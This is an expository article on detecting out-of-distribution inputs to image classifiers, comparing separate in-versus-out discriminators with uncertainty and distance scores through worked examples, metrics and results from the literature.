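# Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a separate in-versus-out classifier or with one classifier's own uncertainty

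## The detection problem and the two approaches

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. The problem is best known in classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the kind of animal in a photograph or the disease behind a skin lesion. Developers choose the list before training, but users may later give the classifier any kind of input. Two common approaches are to train a second classifier to separate familiar inputs from examples of unfamiliar ones, and to use the original classifier's own uncertainty to flag unfamiliar inputs.

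### Why a classifier answers on any input

Most classifiers today are neural networks that compute one number per class, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes and logits a and b, the probability of the first class is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). The probabilities always add up to 1, so none is left for the possibility that the input belongs to none of the classes. They also depend only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 4 and 1 give the first class a probability of 95%, and so do logits of −6 and −9, although those are weak responses to both classes.

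Bendale and Boult (2015) noted in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that a closed-set network has to pick a known class even for an image that no human would put in that class. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs will label an airplane as one or the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may do so with high confidence if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that even when they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class an average probability of 91%.

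A detector computes a numerical score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If high scores indicate familiar inputs, the system accepts every input whose score reaches the threshold and flags the rest, perhaps for a person to review. Accepted inputs keep their labels. A higher threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more familiar ones, so the choice of threshold depends on which mistake is worse.

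### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the classifier's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from any other source. Six collections of images recur in the experiments, sometimes as the familiar data and sometimes as the unfamiliar:

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplane, bird and truck.
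- CIFAR-100: as many photographs of the same size in 100 other classes, some of them close relatives (pickup trucks, for instance).
- SVHN: colour images of house numbers, also 32 by 32, with the ten digits as classes.
- Textures: photographs of surface patterns, such as stripes.
- STL-10: 13,000 labelled photographs in ten classes at a larger size, 96 by 96.
- ImageNet: about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset at 64 by 64.

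An input can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. Researchers call the first difference semantic shift. An example is a photograph of an apple given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no apple class. Most experiments test new classes like this. The second difference, covariate shift, is a change in the appearance of a known class, as in a blurred photograph of a dog. Whether a detector should flag the blurred dog depends partly on its purpose. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count it as in-distribution in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for some forty detection methods, because "dog" is still one of the classifier's labels and a good classifier should find it. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) argue in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that even a known object from an unseen viewpoint breaks the assumption that training and test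 data come from the same source.

Researchers also sort OOD inputs into near and far by how closely they resemble the training data. In the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), near OOD data differ from the training data only in class, while far OOD data also have an obviously different style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near, and SVHN and Textures are far. This sorting is hard to apply to ImageNet because its 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the test sets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" there mostly means "hard for current methods".

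### Two measures

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because, if 99 of every 100 inputs are familiar, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. Researchers therefore mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct acceptances against the rate of wrong ones as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the chance that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose four in-distribution inputs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD inputs score 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40. The in-distribution input scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 83%.

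FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With 200 in-distribution inputs, that threshold accepts 190 of them. If it also accepts 20 of 50 OOD inputs, FPR95 is 40%.

The two measures can give different impressions of the same detector. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), Liang, Li and Srikant tested the softmax probability of a CIFAR-10 classifier on crops from Tiny ImageNet. The AUROC was 95.3%, which seems nearly perfect, but FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning that about a third of the unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich reverse this definition of FPR95, using it for the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the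 OOD ones. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore comparable only where the definitions match, though AUROC is the same under either convention.

### A discriminator or an uncertainty score

To build a separate detector, developers need training outliers, which are OOD examples that stand in for the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet in use. They label the in-distribution examples 1 and the outliers 0, then train a binary classifier, called the discriminator, on both. The score is the discriminator's output, an estimated probability that the input is in-distribution. The discriminator does not use the task's class labels, such as cat or dog. Shafaei and colleagues therefore treat detection as a decision independent of the classification task, one that can use a quite different network. Theory supports this separation. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman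 and colleagues (2026) explain that the best possible score depends only on how common an input is among OOD data relative to in-distribution data. A similar method adds an extra class, the background class, to the task classifier and assigns all the training outliers to it.

An uncertainty score needs no second network and, in its plain form, no outlier examples. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier gives its top class. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts an input if a ten-class classifier gives its top class 0.97 and flags it if the top class gets 0.35. An input from none of the known classes should score low because the probability is spread over several of them, but individual unfamiliar inputs often score high. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average top-class probability of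 72%. Familiar photographs tended to score higher still, so the AUROC was 95%. The AUROC was lower for a digit classifier tested with typeface letters (85%) and poor for a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs (61%). A low maximum can also come from label ambiguity, which is real doubt about which known class a familiar input belongs to, and the score does not distinguish the two causes.

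### Origin of the dispute

In 2015, Bendale and Boult tried thresholding the softmax output and judged it a weak tool that rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel were more hopeful in 2016. They showed that the softmax score worked to some degree on images, text and speech, and proposed it as a baseline for later methods. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also gave the field its name, and the baseline was still not trivial to surpass five years later.

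The case for using one classifier's own uncertainty rested partly on the objection that a separate classifier could not be trained on every kind of unfamiliar input. Bendale and Boult had granted that one can always train with an "other" class, but not with every possible unknown object. Liang and colleagues wrote that out-of-distribution (OOD) examples "can be infinitely many" and that a network able to cover them might have to be exceedingly large. Shafaei and colleagues asked whether a "none" class would contain every possible arrangement of pixels or only natural photographs.

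Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, criticized both approaches. Softmax cannot return "none of the known classes". A background class adds that option but works only if the training outliers represent those that come later. They trained a digit classifier with handwritten letters as its background class and tested it on Devanagari characters. Most of these characters fell in the background region, but many still got high probabilities as digits.

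The sampling objection is correct that nobody can collect every kind of outlier, but the 2016 paper contains evidence that a limited collection can still be very useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an "abnormality module", a small network attached to the classifier that learned to tell clean examples from artificially distorted ones. For speech, they distorted the training examples with synthetic noise, then tested the module on recorded noise from airports, restaurants and trains, and on speech in Chinese. Average AUROC rose from 80% with the softmax score, the uncertainty measure the paper is best known for, to 97% with the module.

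### Who had which data

However, the module had trained on distorted speech and the softmax score had not, so the result doesn't show whether the approach or the additional data made the difference. Much of the literature has this problem because methods require different data. Some, like the plain softmax score, use only in-distribution examples. Others add training outliers chosen without knowledge of what the test will contain. The most favorable setup provides examples of the same outliers the detector will be tested on.

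Liang and colleagues used that last arrangement. Their method, ODIN, improves the softmax score with two adjustable settings, which they chose for each OOD test set using 1,000 images held out from it. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter much, which weakens the objection. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues, who had kept their test outliers out of training and tuning, declined to compare their results directly with ODIN's.

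A fair comparison of the two approaches trains both on the same outliers, because training on outliers can by itself raise AUROC by several points. On near OOD data for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88.0% for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier, and 94.8% after Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given an outlier. Comparing the ordinary classifier with a discriminator trained on outliers would therefore confuse the benefit of the outliers with the benefit of using a discriminator.

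An evaluation must also keep the training outliers separate from the test outliers. Otherwise, detection becomes ordinary classification between two known collections. This happened by oversight in the first version of OpenOOD, where some classes appeared in both sets of outliers. In the later version, the outliers for training, tuning and testing share no classes. Shafaei and colleagues go further with a three-dataset test, in which the test outliers come from a different dataset than the training outliers. Unseen outliers are inputs of a kind absent from the training outliers, and the sampling objection applies fully to them.

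### An example on a line

The difference between the approaches is easy to calculate in an example where each input is a single number. The two known classes, A and B, are equally common and normally distributed, with means of −2 and +2 and unit variance. The training outliers are centered on +8, also with unit variance, and are as numerous as the in-distribution examples.

A good detector accepts the test point 0 and flags the test points +8 and −10. The point 0 lies exactly between the classes, so its label is as ambiguous as possible, but it is not a strange input, since about 16% of all in-distribution inputs fall within one unit of it. The point +8 is six standard deviations from the centre of class B and in the middle of the training outliers. The point −10 is eight standard deviations from the centre of class A, on the side of the line where the training data contain no outliers.

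## What a separate discriminator learns

The example on a line is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how the best possible discriminator would treat each test point. The calculation starts from the loss, the number that training is designed to minimize.

### The loss and its optimum

Let q(x) be the discriminator's output for input x, its estimate of the probability that x is in-distribution. Developers usually train it with binary cross-entropy, a loss that charges −log q(x) for each in-distribution example and −log(1 − q(x)) for each training outlier. An in-distribution example costs 0.11 if the output is 90% and 2.30 if the output is 10%. If in-distribution examples make up a share p(in) of the training set and outliers a share p(out), the average loss is

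p(in) · E_in[−log q(x)] + p(out) · E_out[−log(1 − q(x))],

where E_in and E_out are averages over the two sources.

Suppose the discriminator is flexible enough to give each input any output, whatever it gives the others. The loss is then smallest when the output is best at every x separately. Write p(x|in) for the density of in-distribution inputs at x, which measures how common inputs near x are, and p(x|out) for the density of the training outliers. With a = p(x|in)p(in) and b = p(x|out)p(out), the part of the loss that comes from x is −a log q − b log(1 − q). Its slope in q is −a/q + b/(1 − q), which is negative for small q, positive for large q and zero at q = a/(a + b). The best output is therefore

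p(in|x) = p(x|in)p(in) / [p(x|in)p(in) + p(x|out)p(out)].

The discriminator's optimal output at x is the share of in-distribution examples among all training examples near x. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the same optimum and warn that it describes the limit of infinite training data. Real networks may approach it extremely slowly, and their design makes some solutions more likely than others.

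### A ranking by density ratio

Let r(x) = p(x|in)/p(x|out) be the density ratio and λ = p(out)/p(in) the number of outliers per in-distribution example. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p(x|out)p(in) gives

p(in|x) = r(x) / (r(x) + λ).

For any fixed λ, this rises whenever r(x) rises, so an ideal discriminator ranks inputs in the same order as the density ratio does. Changing the mix of examples changes its outputs but not the ranking. For example, with equally many in-distribution examples and outliers, inputs with ratios of 6 and 1.6 get outputs of 86% and 62%. With nine outliers for every in-distribution example, they get 40% and 15%. A threshold of 50% accepts both inputs in the first case and neither in the second, but the first input ranks higher both times. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that AUROC and FPR95 depend only on this ranking, so the mix affects neither measure.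 *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) likewise treats the mix as a constant factor that adjusting the threshold can offset.

When data is limited, an imbalance between in and out examples can make the discriminator less accurate. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites experiments in which classifiers' density-ratio estimates were severely biased when the two samples differed in size or barely overlapped. Developers often weight the loss so that both classes count equally.

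The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on which Paplhám and colleagues rely, implies that this ratio is the best possible score. For any given rate of false alarms on familiar inputs, a threshold on the density ratio catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs. But the lemma applies to the ratio for the outliers that the detector meets in use, while the discriminator learns the ratio for the outliers in its training set.

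### The three test points

For the example on a line, the density ratio simplifies to

r(x) = ½e^(30 − 6x) + ½e^(30 − 10x).

Both terms shrink as x grows, so the ideal discriminator ranks inputs further left as more familiar. With equal numbers of examples of each kind, its output crosses 50% at about x = 4.9, and it accepts everything to the left of that point.

| Test point | Right decision | Output, outliers around +8 | Output, outliers uniform on [−15, 15] |
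|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accept | above 99.99% | 62% |
| +8 | flag | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| −10 | flag | above 99.99% | below 0.01% |

The discriminator classifies 0 and +8 correctly, but it accepts −10 as in-distribution with near certainty. It ranks −10 as far more familiar than 0 because its output depends only on the ratio of in-distribution density to outlier density, which is about 10^56 at −10 and 10^13 at 0. In-distribution inputs almost never fall near −10, where their density is about 10^−15, but the outlier density there is much smaller, about 10^−71.

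A better network would not correct this, because a discriminator can only assign an input to one of two sources, and the input may come from neither. Hölle and colleagues ran a similar test with two overlapping normal distributions, centred on −0.4 and +0.4, and a small network trained on a million samples. The network was least certain at 0, between the two centres, and grew confident far out, where it had almost no data. They call this overconfident extrapolation, but the confidence is correct for these two distributions, since the exact probability that an input at 6 came from the right-hand one is 99%.

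One remedy is to spread out the training outliers. If they are uniform on [−15, 15], their density there is 1/30, and the discriminator classifies all three points correctly. It now accepts only inputs between about −3.9 and +3.9, so it rejects about 3% of familiar inputs. Its output at 0 drops to 62% because familiar inputs are only 1.6 times as dense there as the outliers.

### Uniform noise as density estimation

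When the outliers are uniformly distributed, the denominator of the density ratio is constant, so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by p(x|in) alone. The discriminator is then a density estimator, a method that learns how common each kind of input is.

This link predates the current literature on neural networks. Engineers looking for faults or intrusions had long trained classifiers to separate their real data from artificial points. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) showed when this method is sound. It defines h as the density of the real data relative to the reference distribution that supplies the artificial points, and calls an input anomalous if h is at or below a chosen level ρ. If real data make up a share 1/(1 + ρ) of the training set, the best classifier accepts exactly the inputs where h exceeds ρ. The paper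 also proves that a classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible value if and only if its accepted region approaches this one. When the training set has equal shares of real and artificial data, ρ is 1, and the best classifier accepts inputs where real data are denser than artificial data.

The definition of an anomaly therefore depends on the reference distribution. Many standard density methods implicitly assume a uniform reference, but Steinwart and colleagues stress that another choice may suit the application better. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) extends their result to a reference of known anomalies, though the density of the anomalies encountered in use remains unknown.

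Bitterwolf and colleagues restate the link for OOD detection in two lemmas. In Lemma 2, they state that the density ratio and the ideal discriminator rank inputs identically for any λ, provided the outliers cover the whole input space. Lemma 3 covers the special case of uniform noise, in which the discriminator ranks inputs as p(x|in) does. According to *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), ranking inputs by in-distribution density gives the best possible AUROC if the OOD inputs are uniform.

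That condition is far from true for images. Users of a photo classifier send it other photographs, and almost never random pixels. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, and its loss fell almost to zero within a few passes through the data. The discriminator reached an AUROC of 100% on noise, but only 71% on SVHN, 47% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on photographs of classrooms. PixelCNN++, a generative model that computes a density for each image, also reached 100% on noise, but scored 53% on CIFAR-100 and 7% on SVHN. The SVHN score means that it nearly always assigned house numbers a higher density than photographs like those it was trained on.

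In theory these two methods rank images identically, but their results on the same test were 71% and 7%. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that noise almost never resembles a photograph, so training does little to control the output on photographs from elsewhere. They regard the differences between methods as accidental.

Adding more noise does not solve the problem in high dimensions. On the line, the accepted region fills 26% of the interval from −15 to 15, so noise points often land in it and close to its edges. If an input had two such coordinates, the region would fill 7% of the square. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and if the region covered 26% of the range of each, it would fill about one part in 10^1800 of the space. Nearly all the noise would lie far from the familiar region, and the discriminator would get no examples from just outside it, where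 they would be most useful.

The method can work when inputs have few dimensions. Steinwart and colleagues described a computer's outgoing network traffic by twelve features and trained on 4,000 real samples and 10,000 uniform ones. Their classifier did about as well as the better of two density models. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) also describes classification against noise as particularly inefficient in high dimensions, but finds that this problem does not extend to outliers that are natural images.

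Noise that stays near the data can't replace such images. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from copies with 10% of the pixels changed. Its AUROC was 55% on SVHN and 47% on CIFAR-100, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Labels and ambiguity

A discriminator's main strength is that its ideal output is the best possible score when the training outliers match the outliers that appear in use. A clinic comes close to this if it knows which irrelevant images its system tends to receive and can collect enough of them.

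Developers can also train a discriminator on unlabelled familiar inputs, which is useful when labels are expensive. When only 10% of the familiar training images had labels, Bitterwolf and colleagues got better detection from a discriminator trained jointly with the classifier than from Outlier Exposure, which doesn't use the unlabelled ones.

Label ambiguity does not affect a discriminator either. Classes A and B are equally likely at the point 0, but the formula contains only their combined density. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. Only one side of the coin differs by country, so given a photograph of the shared side, even a perfect classifier has to spread its probability evenly over the countries. Suppose that the training outliers are poker chips and that the classifier has learned to spread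 its probability evenly on those too. Its output is then the same for a chip as for the shared side of a coin, whereas a discriminator separates the two easily.

The same confusion occurs with real data. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) reports that classifiers trained to assign equal probability to every class on outliers often cannot distinguish these outliers from familiar inputs that resemble several classes. Some later methods combine the discriminator's output with the classifier's.

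Rarity, however, does lower the density ratio for familiar inputs. With uniform outliers, the discriminator's output is 86% at the centre of either class and 62% at 0, only because fewer familiar inputs fall at 0. In street scenes, according to Hölle and colleagues, detectors often confuse rare known objects with unknown ones, and bicycles are among the rarer classes in the training data.

### Gaps and shortcuts

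The formula for p(in|x) becomes 0/0 where neither the familiar data nor the training outliers have any density. The network still outputs a number there, but the loss does not influence it. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to choose training outliers that can occur anywhere in the input space. For images, this advice conflicts with their own results, because uniform noise meets the condition but training on it produces a poor detector.

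Gaps in the data also let the discriminator learn shortcuts. If the two training sets do not overlap, any rule that separates them perfectly minimizes the loss, whether it uses what the photographs show or some trivial difference between the files. The network tends to learn whichever rule is easier. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that when they shrank the outliers with a different resizing method than the familiar images, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy in training but did not generalize to other OOD data.

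Training outliers can also be too easy to recognize because of what they show. When the same group used SVHN as the training outliers for CIFAR-10, a discriminator that shared a network with the classifier reached an AUROC of 100% on new SVHN images. It reached only 55% on CIFAR-100 and 37% on classroom images, which is worse than guessing. SVHN's house numbers look so unlike the CIFAR-10 photographs that the network could separate the two without learning much about either.

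Hölle and colleagues tried to make the discriminator less confident where it had little data. Their version produces two amounts of evidence, one that the input is familiar and one that it is unfamiliar, and training penalizes evidence for the wrong answer. Where both amounts are small, the estimated probability stays near 50%. They trained it on street scenes with objects pasted in from other photographs, then tested it on five collections of road images with unknown objects. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unknown pixels, an ordinary discriminator raised false alarms on an average of 4.4% of the familiar pixels, compared with 2.5% for the new version. However, a probability of 50% is still only a weak warning about an input that resembles neither source of training data.

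### Open and closed regions

Another way to deal with inputs like −10 is to change the shape of the region that the discriminator accepts. A neural network first turns the input into a list of features, z. In a standard binary classifier, the last layer then computes a weighted sum, w·z + b, and maps it to a probability between 0 and 1. The probability exceeds 50% wherever the sum is positive, which is a half-space of the feature space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, however far away. On the line, this region is everything to the left of 4.9, including −10.

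*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) compares this with a radial output, exp(−‖z‖²), where ‖z‖ is the distance of the features from a fixed centre. The output is 100% at the centre and falls toward zero in every direction, so the accepted region is a ball. With cross-entropy, the loss is ‖z‖² for a familiar example and −log(1 − exp(−‖z‖²)) for an outlier, so training pulls familiar examples toward the centre and pushes outliers away. Training can also run without outliers, in which case it only pulls familiar examples toward the centre.

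In the example, the centre is at 0 and the discriminator's only feature is x divided by an adjustable width. The best width for the original training data, where all the outliers are around +8, is about 4.9. With that width, the discriminator accepts inputs between −4.1 and +4.1. Its output is 100% at 0, 7% at +8 and 1.5% at −10, so all three decisions are now right, even though the training data still contain no outliers on the left.

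The improvement comes from an added assumption that familiar inputs lie close together and everything else lies further out. This assumption fits the example well because the centre is in the middle of the familiar data. In a deep network, the ball is in feature space, and the network may still map a very strange input to a point inside it. Liznerski and colleagues claim only that the radial form encourages a bounded region of accepted inputs. In their tests on photographs, the standard output usually did as well as the radial form or slightly better, except when the training outliers were very few or uninformative.

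## What one classifier's uncertainty measures

In the example on a line, a task classifier trains without outliers and learns only to tell class A from class B. Bayes' rule gives its best possible output. Because the two classes are equally common, the odds of B against A at x equal the ratio of their densities, e^(−(x−2)²/2) / e^(−(x+2)²/2), which simplifies to e^(4x). The log-odds are 4x, and the probability of class B is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)).

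At 0, the log-odds are 0 and each class gets 50%. At +8, the log-odds are 32, so class A gets a probability of about 10^−14. At −10, they are −40, and class B gets less than 10^−17. The classifier is more confident at both points than at the centre of class B, where its top-class probability is 99.97%. Researchers have proved that a common family of neural networks behaves similarly far from the training data. A system that flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability would flag the familiar point 0 first and accept +8 and −10. On test outliers centred on +8, its AUROC would be about 0.001%. The classifier's probabilities are correct for any input that comes from A or B but, as with the discriminator at −10, the input may come from neither.

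The uncertainty at 0 is label ambiguity, also called aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not reduce. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8. Unfamiliarity is a lack of training data near the input. The two sometimes coincide. If a new class lay packed tightly around 0, the softmax score would easily detect it, because few familiar inputs split the probability so evenly. The score fails on the line because the outliers lie in the direction where the evidence for one class keeps growing.

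### Scores from the output layer

Unlike the maximum softmax probability, entropy uses all of a classifier's probabilities:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c and a higher value means more uncertainty. Outputs of (50%, 50%, 0%) and (50%, 25%, 25%) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. With two classes, the two scores always rank inputs alike, so entropy fails on the line as well.

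Both scores have trouble when a classifier has many similar classes. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) recount an explanation from 2019. A classifier may recognize a familiar image as a small bird but divide its probability among a dozen species, which makes the image look unfamiliar. Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability raised AUROC by more than ten points in some large-scale tests, but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

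The energy score also uses the logits, z_c, before softmax discards their overall level. In the form where higher means more familiar, it is

log Σ exp(z_c).

The score is 4.05 for logits of 4 and 1 and −5.95 for logits of −6 and −9, although softmax gives both pairs the same probabilities.

However, ordinary classifier training controls only the differences between logits. On the line, the logits −2x and 2x produce the correct log-odds of 4x, and so do −(x + 2)²/2 and −(x − 2)²/2. The first pair gives energy scores of 0.7 at 0, 16 at +8 and 20 at −10, so the familiar point again ranks last. The second pair gives −1.3, −18 and −32, which is the right order because the score equals the log of the in-distribution density plus a constant. Both pairs give the same probabilities and the same training loss, so the energy score works only if the network happens to learn suitable logits. Claros-Olivares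 and Brockmeier's results suggest that this often happens. In their convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, the correct class had a consistently high logit on familiar images, while OOD images got lower and more scattered values.

### Disagreement between networks

Another group of scores compares several outputs for the same input. Monte Carlo dropout gets these outputs from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Developers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the input through the network many times, switching off a different random selection each time. A deep ensemble gets its outputs from several networks that started training from different random values.

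Let p_1, …, p_T be the T lists of class probabilities and p̄ their average. The entropy of the average, H(p̄), mixes label ambiguity with disagreement. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual outputs leaves the disagreement, called the mutual information:

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ H(p_t).

If two networks both predict 50–50, H(p̄) is 0.69 and I is 0. If one gives class A 99% and the other 1%, H(p̄) is still 0.69, but I is 0.64. Researchers use I to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model is right given limited data.

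Disagreement between networks does not help detect unfamiliar inputs on the line. Suppose three networks put the boundary between A and B at −0.1, 0 and +0.1. At the point 0, they disagree mildly, giving class B 60%, 50% and 40%. At +8, all three give class B more than 99.99%. Van Amersfoort and colleagues saw the same behaviour in an ensemble trained on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The networks drew nearly the same diagonal boundary between the crescents and were certain everywhere away from it.

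On photographs, ensembles do better, perhaps because networks can differ more on more complex data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar, and measured an AUROC of 90.6% for one network, 93.3% for five and 94.1% for ten. In *What classifiers know what they don’t?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) split ImageNet into 266 known and 266 unknown classes and compared eight training methods. Ensembles of ordinary classifiers were among the best. *probly* (2026) reports that an ensemble clearly beat a single network on far OOD data for ImageNet. Evidential models, which train one network to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty, were among the worst.

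The benefit seems largest when training data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) tested networks that learn a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, and averaged the outputs from 500 sets of weights sampled from that range. With 5,000 handwritten digits for training and pictures of clothing as OOD data, the entropy of the averaged output reached an AUROC of 94%, compared with 79% for the entropy of an ordinary network's output. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and networks pretrained on ImageNet, the same change raised the AUROC on Textures only from 96% to 97%.

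Mutual information, which should isolate the relevant kind of uncertainty, reached only 56% in that last test. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found it the best of three epistemic measures for CIFAR-10, but warned that this ranking can change with the out-of-distribution data and the test setup.

### Distance in feature space

Distance scores bypass the class probabilities and compare an input's features with those of the training data. In the Mahalanobis method, developers run the training images through the finished classifier and record the features z from the layer before the logits. They compute the mean of the features for each class, μ_c, and one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how features vary around those means. The score is

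s(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where familiar features vary little.

If the feature on the line is x itself, the squared distances are 4 at 0, 36 at +8 and 64 at −10. A threshold of 9 gets all three decisions right and rejects only about 0.1% of familiar inputs. This method needed no outliers, whereas the discriminator needed them on both sides to flag −10.

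The success depends on that feature. A classifier could use the probability of class B as its only feature without losing accuracy. This feature is 0.9997 at the centre of class B and 1.0000 at +8, so the outlier looks almost perfectly typical of the class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse. Training can encourage it, because classification is easier when every member of a class has the same features.

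Their own method, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), builds distance into the training of a single network. Each class has a centroid e_c, a list of n numbers, and a weight matrix W_c that acts on the network's features f(x). The similarity of an input to class c is

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It equals 1 at the centroid and approaches 0 far away. The network predicts the class with the highest similarity and uses that value as its score. Unlike softmax probabilities, the similarities can all be close to 0 at once, so the network can indicate that no known class fits.

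Training uses binary cross-entropy for each class to raise the similarity to the correct centroid and lower the others. The centroids follow a running average of their classes' features. To prevent feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a penalty,

λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²,

where the gradient ∇ₓ measures how strongly the summed similarities respond to small changes in the input. The penalty discourages responses that are either too strong or too weak. They describe their explanation of why it helps as speculative, since features could mathematically still collapse.

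In the CIFAR-10 versus SVHN test, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%, about the level of an ensemble of three to five networks, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. With clothing as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar, DUQ reached 95.5%, compared with 86.1% for an ensemble of five, and ran about four times as fast as that ensemble. But making a network sensitive to its input does not reliably improve detection. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz tried a related constraint on their ImageNet networks and found no significant improvement.

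Van Amersfoort and colleagues also explain why classification and detection can conflict. In their example, inputs have two features, both normally distributed around 0 with unit variance, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The input (1, 1000) is far outside this distribution, but a good classifier ignores the second feature. The labels don't show whether that feature is one that should be ignored, such as the temperature on a distant planet, or a medical measurement whose abnormal value a doctor would want to know about.

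Distance also doesn't fully separate unfamiliarity from label ambiguity. DUQ can represent an ambiguous input by placing two centroids close together and mapping the input between them, which lowers its similarity to both. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had no formal way to tell whether a low score came from ambiguity or unfamiliarity.

### The objection that these scores answer the wrong question

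In a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and colleagues argue that such failures reflect a general problem. They say that uncertainty scores measure doubt about which known label to assign and distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. They consider the resulting errors irreducible, even with a better scoring formula.

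Their clearest demonstration uses a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of the test images correctly. Li and colleagues then gave it photographs of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so training did not push the network to learn one. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

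Three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that used the network's features to separate ImageNet images from real examples of the OOD data, and tested it on held-out images of both kinds. The oracle made errors on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the 1,000, even though it was trained on OOD examples that no practical detector would have. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as error that no score based on those features can avoid.

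That conclusion is a little too strong, because a linear oracle shows only what a flat boundary can separate, and a more flexible classifier might find more in the same features. The limit also comes from the features, so it would affect a discriminator attached to the finished classifier as much as an uncertainty score, but not necessarily a discriminator that learns its own features in a separate network.

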